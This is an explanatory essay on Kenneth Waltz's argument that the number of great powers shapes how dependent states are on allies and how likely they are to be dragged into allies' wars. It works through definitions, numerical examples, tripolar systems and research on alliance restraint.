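# How the number of great powers shapes alliance dependence and chain-ganging

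## What polarity, alliance dependence and chain-ganging mean

Polarity is the number of great powers in the international system. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013) argued that this number affects how easily an ally can pull a state into war. In his view, when there are several great powers of roughly equal strength, each needs its allies so much that it cannot let them lose, and the most reckless member of an alliance can end up deciding for all of them. When there are only two, each is so much stronger than its allies that it can let one of them fail. Waltz (1988) restated the argument briefly in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, comparing Germany in 1914, which followed Austria-Hungary into war, with the United States in 1956, which refused to support Britain and France when they attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and put heavy financial pressure on Britain.

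Christensen and Snyder (1990) later named this danger "chain-ganging" in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*. The term refers to prisoners shackled together, so that if one falls off a cliff, he pulls the others with him.

Whether Waltz was right matters more if the number of great powers is changing. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) judged that the world is probably entering a period of "unbalanced multipolarity", with several great powers of unequal weight, and found little evidence that this would be worse for the United States than the alternatives. On Waltz's argument, it should be worse for the United States and everyone else. The answer also affects what policymakers can do. They generally cannot choose how many great powers there are, as Christensen and Snyder pointed out, so they can only prepare for a danger that comes from the number itself. They could try to reduce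 one that comes from the wording of treaties or from generals' beliefs about the advantages of striking first.

### Counting great powers

A great power, or pole, is a state whose own capabilities put it in the top rank of its time. The word "own" is important, because the strength of a state's allies does not count towards its rank. A world with two such states is bipolar and a world with three or more is multipolar. (A world with one, as many scholars describe the years after the Soviet collapse of 1991, is unipolar.)

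In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the book that made the argument famous, Waltz ranked states on population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence, all taken together. He offered no formula for weighing these against each other and thought that common sense would usually settle who belonged in the top rank. His table gives this list:

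| Year | Great powers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | Turkey, Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain, Austria, France, England | 7 |
| 1800 | Austria, France, Britain, Prussia, Russia | 5 |
| 1875 | Austria-Hungary, France, Britain, Germany, Russia, Italy | 6 |
| 1910 | Austria-Hungary, France, Britain, Germany, Russia, Italy, Japan, United States | 8 |
| 1935 | France, Britain, Germany, Soviet Union, Italy, Japan, United States | 7 |
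| 1945 | United States, Soviet Union | 2 |

Some entries are debatable because capability is a matter of degree, while the theory needs a whole number of great powers. Italy in 1935 is a generous inclusion, but removing it leaves six great powers and doesn't change the argument. Borderline cases matter more when the count is close to two. In 1984, the political scientist Glenn Snyder still classed the world as bipolar, though he granted some movement towards multipolarity. Six years later, Christensen and Jack Snyder noted that Japan had caught up with the Soviet Union in gross national product.

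The table also shows that Waltz had only one change of structure to work with, as he acknowledged. The number of great powers never drops below five until 1945, when it falls to two. Nuclear weapons also arrived in 1945, so they are the obvious rival explanation for whatever differed afterwards. Waltz (2000) ranked them as the greatest change within states in modern history, and perhaps in all of history, but held that they left the structure of the system as it was.

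### Poles and blocs

Europe in 1914 was multipolar in the sense used here because it had six great powers, even though they were divided into two armed blocs. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance, and France, Russia and Britain formed the Triple Entente. The Cold War also had two blocs, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and the Warsaw Pact, but each contained only one great power alongside much weaker states, so it was bipolar.

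Losing an important ally would have hurt Germany in 1914 more than the United States in the Cold War. Without Austria-Hungary, Germany would have stood alone between France and Russia. Without France, the United States would have had a weaker position in Europe but would still have been a match for the Soviet Union. Waltz blamed the trouble of 1914 on the "approximate equality of partners" inside each camp, which meant that any country could commit its associates but none could control them. A split into two camps, which political scientists often call polarization, can occur under either multipolarity or bipolarity, so a study that counts blocs does not test Waltz's claim about great powers.

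### Alliances and dependence

In *High, Dry and Allied*, Rubin (2026) defines an alliance as an institution based on a formal agreement between states about when they will or will not use military force with respect to one another. This includes promises to stay neutral or not to attack. The argument about chain-ganging mostly concerns defence pacts, whose members promise to help one another if attacked. Even a defence pact can let members decide what help to give. Article 5 of the NATO treaty commits each member to assist an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include armed force. No court or police force can make members keep their promises, and Rubin writes that European governments in NATO now worry that the United States might not keep its own.

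A state facing a strong rival can build up its own forces and economy (internal balancing) or add the strength of allies (external balancing). According to Waltz, states rely on both when there are more than two great powers. Alliance dependence is how heavily a state relies on an ally, meaning how much worse off it would be if that ally left or was defeated.

Glenn Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, distinguished two forms of dependence. A state is directly dependent on an ally when it needs the ally's military help to defend itself. It is indirectly dependent when it could defend itself alone but has a strategic interest in preventing a rival from controlling the ally. The stronger partner in an alliance is usually less directly dependent and more indirectly dependent. Snyder's example was NATO, where the Europeans needed American protection. The Americans did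 not need European protection, but they still wanted to contain Soviet power. A superpower's dependence can therefore be low without being zero, and Waltz's critics question how low it really was.

### One quarrel, told five ways

Suppose A and B have signed a defence pact. B has an old quarrel with C over a border valley in which A has no interest.

Abandonment is an ally's failure to give the support expected of it. Suppose C invades B without provocation. A's pact with B obliges A to send troops, and B's generals are counting on them, but A only sends a note of protest. Snyder used the word more narrowly, for breaking a specific obligation, and excluded cases where a state simply leaves the alliance or changes sides.

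Now suppose C invades in the same way, but A fights. A's leaders still care nothing for the valley, but they gave their word, and their other allies are watching. This is entanglement, because the alliance has drawn A into a conflict that B did nothing to provoke. *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict*, a commentary in The Strategist, argues that loopholes in treaties cannot remove this motive, since leaders may fight for fear that staying out will hurt their credibility.

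In the next version, B moves first. Its government, confident of A's backing, sends the army into the valley. C strikes back, and A goes to war to rescue B. This is entrapment, meaning entanglement caused by an ally's reckless or aggressive conduct. Usage varies, which can mislead readers. In *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, Peh, Park and Paik (2026) apply "entrapment" to any involvement in an ally's conflict in which a state has little or no interest of its own, whoever started the conflict.

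Whether alliances have drawn the United States into wars depends partly on which definition is used. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reviewed the existing research for the RAND Corporation in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* They concluded that entanglement had contributed to American involvement in the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and in two lesser conflicts in the Taiwan Strait, though it was never the only cause. They also reported that scholars had found no case in which the United States fought for an ally that its own promise had emboldened. The same record therefore supports both the claim that alliances pull the United States into wars and the claim that reckless allies never have. It is limited evidence about a multipolar world, because in all five conflicts the United States was either one of two great powers or the only one, and Waltz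 expected reckless allies to have the least influence over a state in that position.

To illustrate chain-ganging, suppose again that B is blameless, but that A's treaty has a loophole that would let A stay out of the war without harming its reputation. A fights anyway, because C is nearly its equal and A would face C alone if B fell. A is acting for its own safety and might have fought without a treaty. Chain-ganging is thus defined by the follower's motive, whereas entrapment is defined by the leading state's conduct, so either can occur without the other. Waltz's argument is most worrying when they coincide, because an ally that is both reckless and indispensable is hard to restrain. A could threaten to let B fight alone, but B knows that carrying out the threat would endanger A.

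The last version adds another great power, D. C has grown strong enough to threaten A, B and D. A wants C stopped and could help, but it keeps its army small and hopes that B and D will do the fighting. This is buck-passing, which means leaving other states to stop a common threat. It can look like abandonment to B, and sometimes it is, but a state can also pass the buck to a state it has promised nothing.

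The usual historical examples are Europe before 1914 for chain-ganging and Europe in the 1930s for buck-passing. Christensen and Snyder treated the two as opposite errors to which multipolar systems are prone, doing too much for allies and doing too little. They also saw that a theory that allows both a policy and its opposite predicts neither, so they added the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier, in fact or in the belief of decision-makers.

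A's leaders do not know in advance which case they face. If they back B firmly, B may grow bolder and entrap them. If they hold back, B may decide that the pact is worthless and come to terms with C, leaving A without an ally. Glenn Snyder called this choice the alliance security dilemma and argued that it is more severe in multipolar alliances than in bipolar ones. He credited the pairing of abandonment and entrapment to Michael Mandelbaum.

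### Outbreak and spread

A war breaks out when B and C begin shooting at each other, and it spreads when A joins. In every version of the invented case in which A fights, A enters a quarrel that B and C already had, so the case directly shows only that the alliance made the war larger. Showing that the alliance also caused the war to begin requires a further argument, such as that B might never have risked the valley without A behind it. That argument needs evidence about what B's leaders expected, which A's later entry does not provide.

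The distinction matters for the First World War, the most famous case. Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause that war's outbreak. One could accept the second conclusion and still believe that ties between allies turned a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a European one. How often wars begin and how many states join them are also separate statistics, and a change in the number of great powers need not move both in the same direction.

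### Stability and peace

Waltz's best-known conclusion is that bipolar systems are more stable than multipolar ones. In *Theory of International Politics*, he defined a system as stable as long as no central authority takes charge of the states in it and the number of great powers does not change in a way that matters. Most readers will take "stable" to mean "peaceful", but a system can survive in Waltz's sense even while its states fight wars that kill many people.

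Whether the multipolar or the bipolar system did better depends on whether they are judged by how long they survived or by peace among the great powers. According to the table above, the multipolar system lasted from at least 1700 to 1945, remaining multipolar through the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War. The bipolar system ended within half a century, but its two great powers never fought an open war with each other. Chain-ganging matters by both standards, since a war that pulls in every great power may also destroy some of them. Christensen and Snyder describe the threat to stability in this way.

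By 1988 Waltz was writing openly about peace. He asked how changes in the system affect the expected frequency of war, and he named the shift from a multipolar to a bipolar world as a major reason the postwar peace had lasted. But he meant peace between the great powers. He thought the characteristic fault of a two-power world was overreaction, which he considered the lesser evil because at worst it leads to spending on unneeded arms "and possibly the fighting of limited wars". The wars in Korea and Vietnam were limited in that sense, and they killed millions of people. Someone who counts every war, or every death, could accept all of Waltz's reasoning about allies and still not call the bipolar world more peaceful.

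## Why more great powers are said to mean more dependence on allies

Waltz made his case about allies in the eighth chapter of *Theory of International Politics* and condensed it in his 1988 article. He wrote it as continuous prose, but it is easier to test as a list:

1. When there are only two great powers, neither can recruit another great power against its rival, so each has to match the other mainly by building up its own strength.
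2. When there are three or more, a great power can gain or lose the support of another great power, and that can tip the balance.
3. Allies of nearly equal strength are indispensable to one another, because losing one would leave the others much weaker than their opponents.
4. Each state must therefore shape its policy to keep its allies.

Nothing in this list shows that dependence can drag a state into a war. That claim needs a separate argument, because a state could depend heavily on an ally that never asked it to do anything dangerous.

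The first premise needs the word "mainly" because both superpowers had allies during the Cold War, and Waltz granted that leaders want the contributions of their weaker allies, though he thought these "of relatively small importance". In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz added that competition among more than two powers is also more complicated, because uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of powers grows, and states find it hard to judge how strong a coalition is or whether it will hold together. Counting the possible alignments supports him. Two great powers can oppose each other in only one way, while six, the number in Europe in 1914, can divide into two camps in 31 ways.

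Alliances can tip the balance, but states may not rely on them often. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, found that over the past two centuries great powers consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances, but typically avoided balancing through alliances. Most of that period was multipolar, so if Parent and Rosato are right, great powers with plenty of potential allies still behaved much as Waltz expected two superpowers to behave. This narrows his argument without refuting it, since even if alliances were rare, their members may still have needed each other badly. But great powers need not all depend on allies just because there are many of them.

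### Flexible alignment and rigid strategy

Waltz framed his conclusion as a paradox in which states have little freedom to choose their strategy when they can easily change partners, while the leading states have a great deal of freedom when changing partners is hard.

In a system of five great powers, each may lose its partner to another power and may hope to win a new one, so it needs a strategy that satisfies its present allies without alienating possible future ones. Because allies never have identical interests, those of nearly equal strength have to compromise, and Waltz thought they could easily end up with the lowest common denominator. In a bipolar world, a weaker ally can turn only to the other great power, which is usually the one it fears, so the alliance leader can change course without much risk that its followers will leave.

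Snyder presented his own analysis as an elaboration of this idea and gave an example from before 1914. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, saw that the tightening of the Entente was provoking Germany, but he could do little to reassure the Germans because he feared that Russia and France would abandon Britain if he tried. Snyder thought that the United States and the Soviet Union had no similar problem when they wanted to conciliate each other.

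The paradox has a weak point. If B can leave A for D, A may be able to replace B with D, just as a company with many possible suppliers does not normally depend heavily on any one of them. Flexible alignment makes a state dependent only if replacements are scarce, slow to arrive or unattractive, a condition missing from Waltz's slogan.

Waltz's main example also fits the slogan poorly. In his account, Germany followed Austria-Hungary in 1914 for fear that its ally would be destroyed, which can happen even if the ally has no other partner to turn to. Waltz mentioned the dangers of both defeat and defection, but flexibility of alignment explains only defection. The importance of an ally's defeat depends on how much of the alliance's strength would be lost with it.

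### What it costs to lose an ally

Suppose military strength comes in units that can be added together. In the multipolar case, two allied powers with 25 and 20 units face another pair with the same strengths, and one of the 25-unit powers loses its ally. In the bipolar case, a leader with 75 of its alliance's 100 units faces a rival alliance that also has 100, and the leader loses an ally with 5 units.

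| | Multipolar case | Bipolar case |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at the start | 45 against 45 | 100 against 100 |
| Balance if the ally drops out | 25 against 45 | 95 against 100 |
| Balance if the ally changes sides | 25 against 65 | 95 against 105 |
| Growth the leader needs to restore parity if the ally drops out | 80% | 7% |
| Growth the leader needs to restore parity if the ally changes sides | 160% | 13% |

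The last two rows show how internal balancing affects dependence. A large power that loses a small ally can make up the difference from its own resources. A power that loses a near-equal ally would have to almost double its strength, which no government can do during a crisis. If the bipolar leader lost every ally, it would face 100 units with 75, still a better ratio than the 25 against 45 left to a power that loses a near-equal ally.

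In this example, the multipolar allies depend on each other. Either would be in trouble alone, and the weaker one would have 20 units against 45. Dependence in the bipolar alliance is mostly one-sided, because an ally with 5 units could not defend itself alone against 100, while its leader would lose little without it.

These invented figures for the bipolar case are close to the ones Waltz reported for the Cold War. In 1976, the United States accounted for about 75% of NATO's military spending and the Soviet Union for well over 90% of the Warsaw Pact's. If spending measured strength, the United States could have replaced its allies' contributions by spending a third more, and the Soviet Union by spending less than a ninth more.

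But spending shows only what a government pays for now, which may be far less than it could pay for. According to the Stimson Center, the United States had only the 19th-largest military in 1939 and by far the most powerful one five years later. A 1939 table of alliance contributions would have made it look like a minor partner. Similarly, Western Europe's wealth and industry in 1976 would have been worth more to a superpower that controlled them than the Europeans' share of NATO spending suggests.

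The example also assumes that danger rises steadily as the odds get worse. If the larger side always wins, losing 5 units is as bad as losing 20, because either loss turns parity into inferiority. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win, neither loss is fatal, since even 65 against 25 is less than three to one. Waltz's contrast is sharpest when the strength needed to win lies between these extremes.

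### Where dependence comes from

The arithmetic becomes more realistic with Snyder's distinction between direct dependence (needing an ally's help to defend oneself) and indirect dependence (needing to keep the ally out of a rival's hands). He traced direct dependence to four things: how far a state's forces fall short of its adversary's, how much help the ally can supply, how serious the state's quarrel with the adversary is, and whether the state could find another partner. The number of great powers affects several of these factors but is not itself one of them.

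Snyder divided quarrels into conflict, meaning incompatible interests, and tension, meaning how likely it seems that the conflict will soon lead to war. Both increase a state's dependence on its allies. A state can therefore become much more dependent within weeks as a crisis deepens, even if the number and strength of the great powers stay the same. A state can also make itself more dependent by making a firm promise to one ally, since this tends to rule out alternatives.

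Indirect dependence rests on how much a rival would gain by taking over the ally and whether the rival could do it. Snyder noted that Austria-Hungary had an interest in keeping Germany out of Russian hands. This interest had no practical effect, because Germany could hold its own against Russia unless the Russians had already conquered Austria-Hungary. In the worked example, the rows in which the ally changes sides roughly indicate indirect dependence, since a conquered ally's resources may also go to the enemy. The loss in the bipolar case is still small, but it would be larger if the ally were rich and poorly defended.

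Dependence also affects bargaining between allies. Before 1914, France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so the French tightened that alliance by increasing their own commitment. Britain needed France more than France needed Britain, so the French could get a firmer commitment from Britain. France's bargaining strength therefore varied by ally within the same multipolar system.

*Alliance Politics*, by Snyder, later examined 22 episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914. These episodes are a good source on how dependence varied among the great powers of that period. They can't show that dependence would have been lower with only two great powers, because the period has no alliances from such a system to compare them with.

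His 1984 model of how multipolar alliances form rests on three assumptions, which he stated openly:

- No state is aggressive, but none can be sure of the others' intentions.
- The states are roughly equal in military strength.
- Wars develop too fast for states to put together an effective defensive alliance after the fighting has begun.

The assumption about intentions gives even peaceful states a reason to look for allies. The assumption about time helps answer the objection that a state can always replace a lost partner, because a replacement that takes months to find is useless in a war that may be decided in weeks. But Snyder thought this had been true only since about 1870. Before then, wars moved more slowly, and states felt much less pressure to form alliances in peacetime. Europe was multipolar throughout the eighteenth century and most of the nineteenth, so even when there are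 many great powers, states can evidently depend less on allies than Waltz's argument implies.

Rough equality is the more awkward assumption for Waltz. Snyder could reasonably assume it in a model of Europe between 1870 and 1939, and he noted that weaker states would have different motives for allying. But Waltz wanted to explain allies' need for each other by the number of great powers. If near-equality has to be assumed separately, it may explain most of that need.

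### Number or inequality

All the differences in the worked example came from the relative size of the allies, and the table's figures would be the same without the labels "multipolar" and "bipolar". Waltz often reasoned from relative size too, contrasting alliances "among equals" with alliances "among unequals".

The number of great powers still matters, partly by definition. If there are only two and they are rivals, all their allies must come from below the top rank, so neither can have a single ally nearly its equal. With more than two, a great power can have such an ally. Waltz also gave an empirical reason. Great powers tend to be larger when there are fewer of them, and a larger state has a greater variety of resources at home, so it can manage more easily by itself.

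However, the definition of bipolarity does not specify how far other states must lag behind the two great powers. On one measure described by the Stimson Center, a world is bipolar if two states jointly hold half of its power resources. For example, two great powers might have 26 units each and six smaller states 8 each, with three of the smaller states on either side. This world is bipolar because the two leaders hold 52 of the 100 units, and no other state has even a third of either leader's strength. Yet a leader that loses one ally has to grow by 31% to compensate. If it loses all three, it has 26 units against 50, which is slightly worse than the position of the deserted power in the multipolar case. If the three allies acted together, they could bargain with their leader almost as equals.

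Geography can make even a tiny ally pivotal. In the earlier example, if 30 of the leader's 75 units can reach the battlefield only through the ports of an ally worth 5, losing that ally costs the alliance 35 usable units, leaving 65 against 100. The ally's share of military spending would not show how much the alliance depends on it.

Unbalanced multipolarity can also produce less dependence than Waltz expected. Suppose that powers with 40 and 20 units face powers with 35 and 25. If the strongest loses its partner, it has 40 against 60, which is a disadvantage but a smaller one than 25 against 45. The partner alone would have 20 against 60. There are four great powers, as in the original example, but the strongest is less dependent on its ally, while the ally is more dependent on it.

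Allies therefore seem to be dispensable because of inequality within an alliance, and the number of great powers matters because it limits how equal two allies can be. This supports a weaker but still useful version of Waltz's claim, that in a world of two great powers the alliance leaders can probably do without any given ally. Whether they can in a particular case depends on the gap between them and everyone else, and on what the allies contribute besides money. Waltz had good evidence of a wide gap in 1976, but it could not have come from counting great powers.

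### Three great powers, and more than three

Waltz distinguished between multipolar systems by their number of great powers. In *Theory of International Politics* he thought three a particularly bad number, because two powers can easily gang up on the third, divide the spoils and return the system to bipolarity. He considered four the lowest acceptable number, since two powers can ally against the other two. Many writers saw another threshold at five, which leaves one power free to act as a balancer by joining the weaker side. Waltz gave this little weight because he thought the necessary conditions were historically unlikely. Beyond five he saw increasing complications but no further threshold.

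With three equal powers of 30 units each, any two have 60 units against the third's 30, and the third has no other great power to ally with. Scholars dispute whether this makes war more likely. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, reports Wagner's (1986) argument that such a system is inherently peaceful. If A attacks B and takes its resources, C cannot make up the difference, so C has to help B. A can foresee this and has little reason to attack. On this view, C depends completely on B's survival, with or without a treaty, and that dependence keeps the peace. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) went further and argued that three powers are more stable than two, because a declining power in a bipolar system has no third power to rescue it.

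Motin sides with Randall Schweller, whose 1998 study is the standard work on systems of three great powers, or tripolarity. They think such systems have the tension of bipolarity without the flexibility of larger systems. The powers watch each other constantly, none can balance a combination of the other two, and none has any choice of partner. Schweller also treated states' intentions as a separate variable, which matters for Wagner's argument because it holds only if C cares more about stopping A than about getting a share of B. If C is greedy enough, or expects B to lose anyway, it may join the attack.

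Strength matters as well as number. Schweller distinguished four ways in which power can be distributed among three great powers, and Motin works through the one in which all three differ. A has 9 points, B has 6 and C has 3. The victors divide the loser's points, with the stronger taking two-thirds:

| Winning pair | Loser | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | A has 11, B has 7 |
| A and C | B | A has 13, C has 5 |
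| B and C | A | B has 12, C has 6 |

B and C do best by joining forces against A. Together they have exactly A's 9 points, and neither has another potential ally. A can match them alone. Only the two weaker powers therefore depend on an ally, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that three great powers are more dependent than two. C's position is poor even if it wins, because it has exchanged a neighbour with 9 points for one with 12. Motin observes that C has the greatest interest in keeping all three powers in existence.

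There is little evidence on real systems of three great powers. Schweller classed the world as tripolar from 1936 through the Second World War, with Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the great powers, whereas Waltz had counted seven in 1935. Motin also rejects Schweller's count, arguing that his own figures for 1940 put France among the leading military powers. Motin instead studies the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and China in the third and sixth centuries AD, and concludes that tripolar systems are more violent than others and that the two weaker powers usually combine. The three cases differ in almost everything except the number of powers, so any pattern they share is stronger evidence about tripolarity. But because all three were tripolar, they are better evidence of how three powers behave than of whether two or four would have fought less.

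As the number of great powers rises beyond four, dependence on any one ally should tend to fall. Suppose that all the great powers are equal and divide evenly into two camps. With four, a power that loses its ally is outnumbered two to one. With six, losing one ally leaves two powers against three, and with eight, three against four. The bipolar leader with 75 units faces the same three-to-four odds after losing all its allies.

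Real powers are not equal, and having more of them adds to the uncertainty that worried Waltz, so a state might hold on to an ally because it can't tell who else would help. But the sharp distinction in his argument is between two great powers and more than two. It gives no reason to expect that each of eight great powers would need a particular ally more than each of four would.

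## How dependence could drag an ally into war, and why it might not

A state that depends on an ally can still try to stay out of the ally's quarrels by warning that it will not help. Chain-ganging happens only if this warning fails. In the hypothetical quarrel over the border valley, A's warning fails if B expects A to fight rather than lose B as an ally.

Tierney, quoted in an E-International Relations essay on the First World War, summarised the argument as a story about a hawk that wants war and a dove that wants peace. The dove cannot restrain the hawk by threatening to stay out of the war, because the hawk's defection or defeat "would cripple its own security". Knowing this, the hawk behaves recklessly, and the dove reluctantly follows. This involves two separate claims: that the dove will join a war once it has begun, and that the hawk will count on this when deciding whether to start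 one.

Waltz argued that the dove also has reason to follow because refusing to back an ally publicly shows that the alliance is divided. But he claimed that a reckless member can decide for the whole alliance only if the opposing blocs look closely balanced and are competing over something important.

### When a state would join a war

A simple rule, offered only as an illustration, shows what the argument needs. A joins the war if q × L exceeds C, where:

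- L is A's loss if its ally falls
- q is how much A's joining raises the ally's chance of survival
- C is the cost of the war to A

(Since C now stands for a cost, the hostile state from the earlier example becomes simply "the rival".)

| | Near-equal ally | Minor ally |
|---|---|---|
| L | 100 | 5 |
| q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| q × L | 50 | 2.5 |
| C | 30 | 30 |
| A's decision | Joins | Stays out |

The rule supports Waltz's contrast between equal and unequal alliances. With these values of q and C, A joins the war for any ally whose loss would cost it more than 60. A would not join for the minor ally even if its help were certain to save that ally (q = 1), because losing the ally would cost A less than the war. A superpower could therefore rationally stay out of a small ally's war.

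But dependence alone is not enough to make A join. If A's help would not change whether the ally wins, q is zero, and A stays out however much it needs the ally. A's help tends to matter most when the two blocs are closely matched, so a close balance between them raises q. L rises instead when the members of A's own bloc are nearly equal.

The E-International Relations essay also quotes Glenn Snyder's later judgement that the great powers before 1914 saw losing allies as the worst case and war as "only second worst". For them, L was greater than C, which is necessary for joining but not sufficient. For example, if L is 100 and C is 80, a state with a q of 0.5 stays out.

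The cost of war, C, matters just as much. In the near-equal case, A stays out once C exceeds 50. Nuclear weapons could raise C far above that, so they could keep even heavily dependent allies from following one another into war, whatever the number of great powers.

L also depends on how badly the ally loses. If the rival only wanted to retake the valley, A might lose 20 from B's defeat, and q × L would be 10. A could then let B lose the valley and step in only if the rival marched on B's capital. B can believe A's threat to stand aside, since carrying it out would not endanger A, and the threat means B would no longer gain from its adventure. But A needs time to see how far the rival will go, and leaders will doubt that they have it if they believe that whoever attacks first wins quickly.

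### Why a reckless ally might listen

Tierney criticized the logic of chain-ganging, drawing on research into how allies restrain one another. Near-equal allies depend on each other, as in the earlier example of the powers with 25 and 20 units, so a hawk that cannot win alone has good reason to listen to its partner. The story of the hawk and the dove focuses instead on the dove's fear of losing the hawk.

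Some people at the time thought Europe's alliances worked this way. The Times, quoted in E-International Relations, wrote in April 1914 that a power considering war first had to satisfy its partners that the quarrel was "necessary and just".

B might still call A's bluff, but it would have to be very confident. Suppose that B gains 20 by going to war with A's support, loses 100 by going to war without it, and gets nothing by staying at home. War is then worthwhile only if B thinks A is more than 83% likely to help, so a 17% chance that A will stay out is enough to hold B back. These numbers are illustrative too, but modest doubt will be enough whenever B would lose much more by fighting without A than it would gain by fighting with A's support.

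B can't be sure A would fight, because it cannot see A's estimates of q, L and C. In the near-equal case, A joins only if it thinks its help would raise B's chance of survival by more than 30 percentage points. If B thinks there is a one-in-five chance that A's leaders expect a smaller gain, B does better not to go to war, even if A would have fought. A's warning can therefore restrain B even when B thinks A is probably bluffing.

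This objection gives the hawk a reason not to start a war, but it does not change what the dove does once a war is under way. If B misjudges A, or if the rival attacks, A still compares 50 with 30 and joins. In *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, Christensen and Snyder replied to Tierney that they had only tried to explain why European wars spread. The objection does more damage to Waltz's argument, because an adventurous ally can set the alliance's policy only if it is confident the others will follow.

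### Restraining an ally without inviting an attack

If A keeps B in doubt about A's support, the rival may come to doubt it too. Snyder described a state in A's position as trying to restrain its ally without alienating it, while also deterring its opponent without provoking it. Any message A sends advances some of these four aims but undermines others.

| A's message | Effect on B | Effect on the rival |
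|---|---|---|
| A will fight beside B | Reassures B, but may embolden it | Deters the rival, but may provoke it |
| B may have to fight alone | Restrains B, but may alienate it | Reassures the rival, but may tempt it to attack |

According to Snyder, a vague commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm one gives it more leverage over its adversary. The state might try to tell its ally one thing and its adversary another, but diplomatic messages can leak, which limits how far the two can differ. Snyder thought that either of two consistent policies might well keep the peace. The state could support its ally and warn the adversary, at the risk of making the adversary more hostile, or it could restrain its ally and conciliate the adversary, at the risk of alienating the ally. Mixing the two policies promised a better outcome, but it depended on ambiguous messages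 and could also end worse, especially in conditions like those of 1914.

A could compromise by promising to help B if the rival attacks it and refusing to help if B attacks the rival. If everyone believed both the promise and the refusal, this would largely meet all four aims. But the joining rule doesn't depend on who started the war. A loses 100 if it loses a near-equal ally, whether that ally was the victim or the aggressor, so B has reason to doubt that A would refuse. The compromise also requires A to decide who the aggressor was, and each side will probably blame the other.

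Game theorists have studied the same trade-off. According to *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, opponents are more willing to challenge an alliance they consider unreliable, but states that doubt their allies are less willing to escalate a dispute. Doubt about A's support could therefore either increase or reduce the total number of wars.

Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, were more favourable to firm support. They agreed that alliances can create moral hazard, meaning that a state takes more risks because it does not bear all the consequences, but showed that this can also strengthen deterrence and prevent destructive conflicts. In the valley example, A's backing might make B willing to fight for land that it would otherwise have surrendered, and a rival that foresees this may never invade. This benefit arises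 only if the rival is the one that wants to move the border. If B wants the valley, its greater willingness to fight makes war more likely.

### Evidence that allies restrain one another

A state can try to restrain an ally without threatening to abandon it. Hwang (2025), in *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, lists mediation, public criticism and sanctions alongside threats of abandonment. Milder threats are easier to believe, because a state that would never let its ally fall may still be willing to delay a loan or a shipment of weapons.

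Hwang traces the theory of restraint in unequal alliances to Jeremy Pressman's *Warring Friends* (2008). Pressman's historical cases include the alliances the United States formed with South Korea in 1953 and Taiwan in 1954, largely to restrain its new partners, and Egypt's alliances with Syria in the 1960s. Hwang infers from this research that a state needs far more resources than its ally to restrain it effectively.

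Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014), in *To Concede or to Resist?*, built a game-theoretic model of a challenger that makes a demand, the target of the demand, and the target's ally. In the model, the alliance affects both what the challenger demands and how the target responds. If the target values the alliance highly, its ally can persuade it to concede by advising it to settle. The paper's statistical analysis of militarized disputes between states supported this prediction.

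The finding is good evidence that allies can talk a state out of fighting. But it concerns states responding to another state's demand, and chain-ganging is most worrying when the ally itself is reckless. An ally determined to seize territory may be harder to persuade than one deciding whether to give it up.

Hwang tested whether weaker states allied with a major power are less likely than others to respond to a crisis with military means, which included threats and displays of force as well as fighting. The main analysis covered 651 cases of a state in a crisis between 1918 and 2011, and it adjusted for the fact that some pairs of states are more prone to crises than others. It produced these estimates:

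| State's position | Probability of a military response |
|---|---|
| No defence pact | 56% |
| Defence pact, but not as the weaker ally of a major power | 50% |
| Weaker ally of a major power | 40% |

The margins of error around these figures overlap considerably. Simpler models gave weaker results, and in one limited to states with defence pacts, having a major-power ally made no statistically significant difference. Restraint is also not the only possible explanation for the pattern. A state with a powerful protector may feel safe enough to negotiate even if the protector puts no pressure on it.

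When Hwang split the cases by period, the effect was statistically significant only in 1946–1990. This fits Waltz's view that the superpowers could control their allies. Hwang gives a similar explanation, arguing that weaker states in a bipolar world had no viable alternative to their protector. But the analysis had only 88 cases from 1918–1945, compared with 277 from the Cold War, and the estimate for the earlier period is so imprecise that the effect could have been just as large then. Hwang's results therefore do not establish that restraint was weaker when there were more great powers.

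They also provide little evidence about whether near-equal great powers can restrain one another, the point on which Tierney and Waltz disagree. The data begin in 1918, too late to cover the alliances that fought the First World War, and the hypothesis concerns unequal allies. Waltz could readily accept evidence that a strong state can restrain a weak one.

Strong states can sometimes restrain their allies, but not always. In November 2010, North Korea fired about 170 shells at the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong. According to Hwang, South Korea prepared a massive retaliation, and the United States persuaded it to moderate its response. During the Cold War, the United States and Britain tried to keep their ally Pakistan from fighting India because they wanted it to concentrate on the Communist bloc. Pakistan fought India in 1965 and 1971 anyway. Neither the United States nor Britain joined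 those wars, which is consistent with the rule that a state stays out when its ally's defeat would harm it less than fighting would.

### When restraint fails

A can restrain B most easily before B has acted. In a fait accompli, B acts first and leaves A to deal with the result, so A loses its chance to argue, threaten or delay. Waltz saw this tactic in Austria-Hungary's conduct in 1914 and in the Anglo-French attack on Egypt in 1956. It failed in 1956 because the United States could oppose its allies without endangering itself. A fait accompli does not change q, L or C, so it should work only on a partner that needs its ally enough to join once the fighting has started.

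A closely matched rival bloc makes it harder for A to restrain B because it makes A's help more valuable, and B can usually see this too. B then has less reason to doubt that A will fight. A also has more to fear from a public quarrel with B, since the rival might think the alliance is breaking up.

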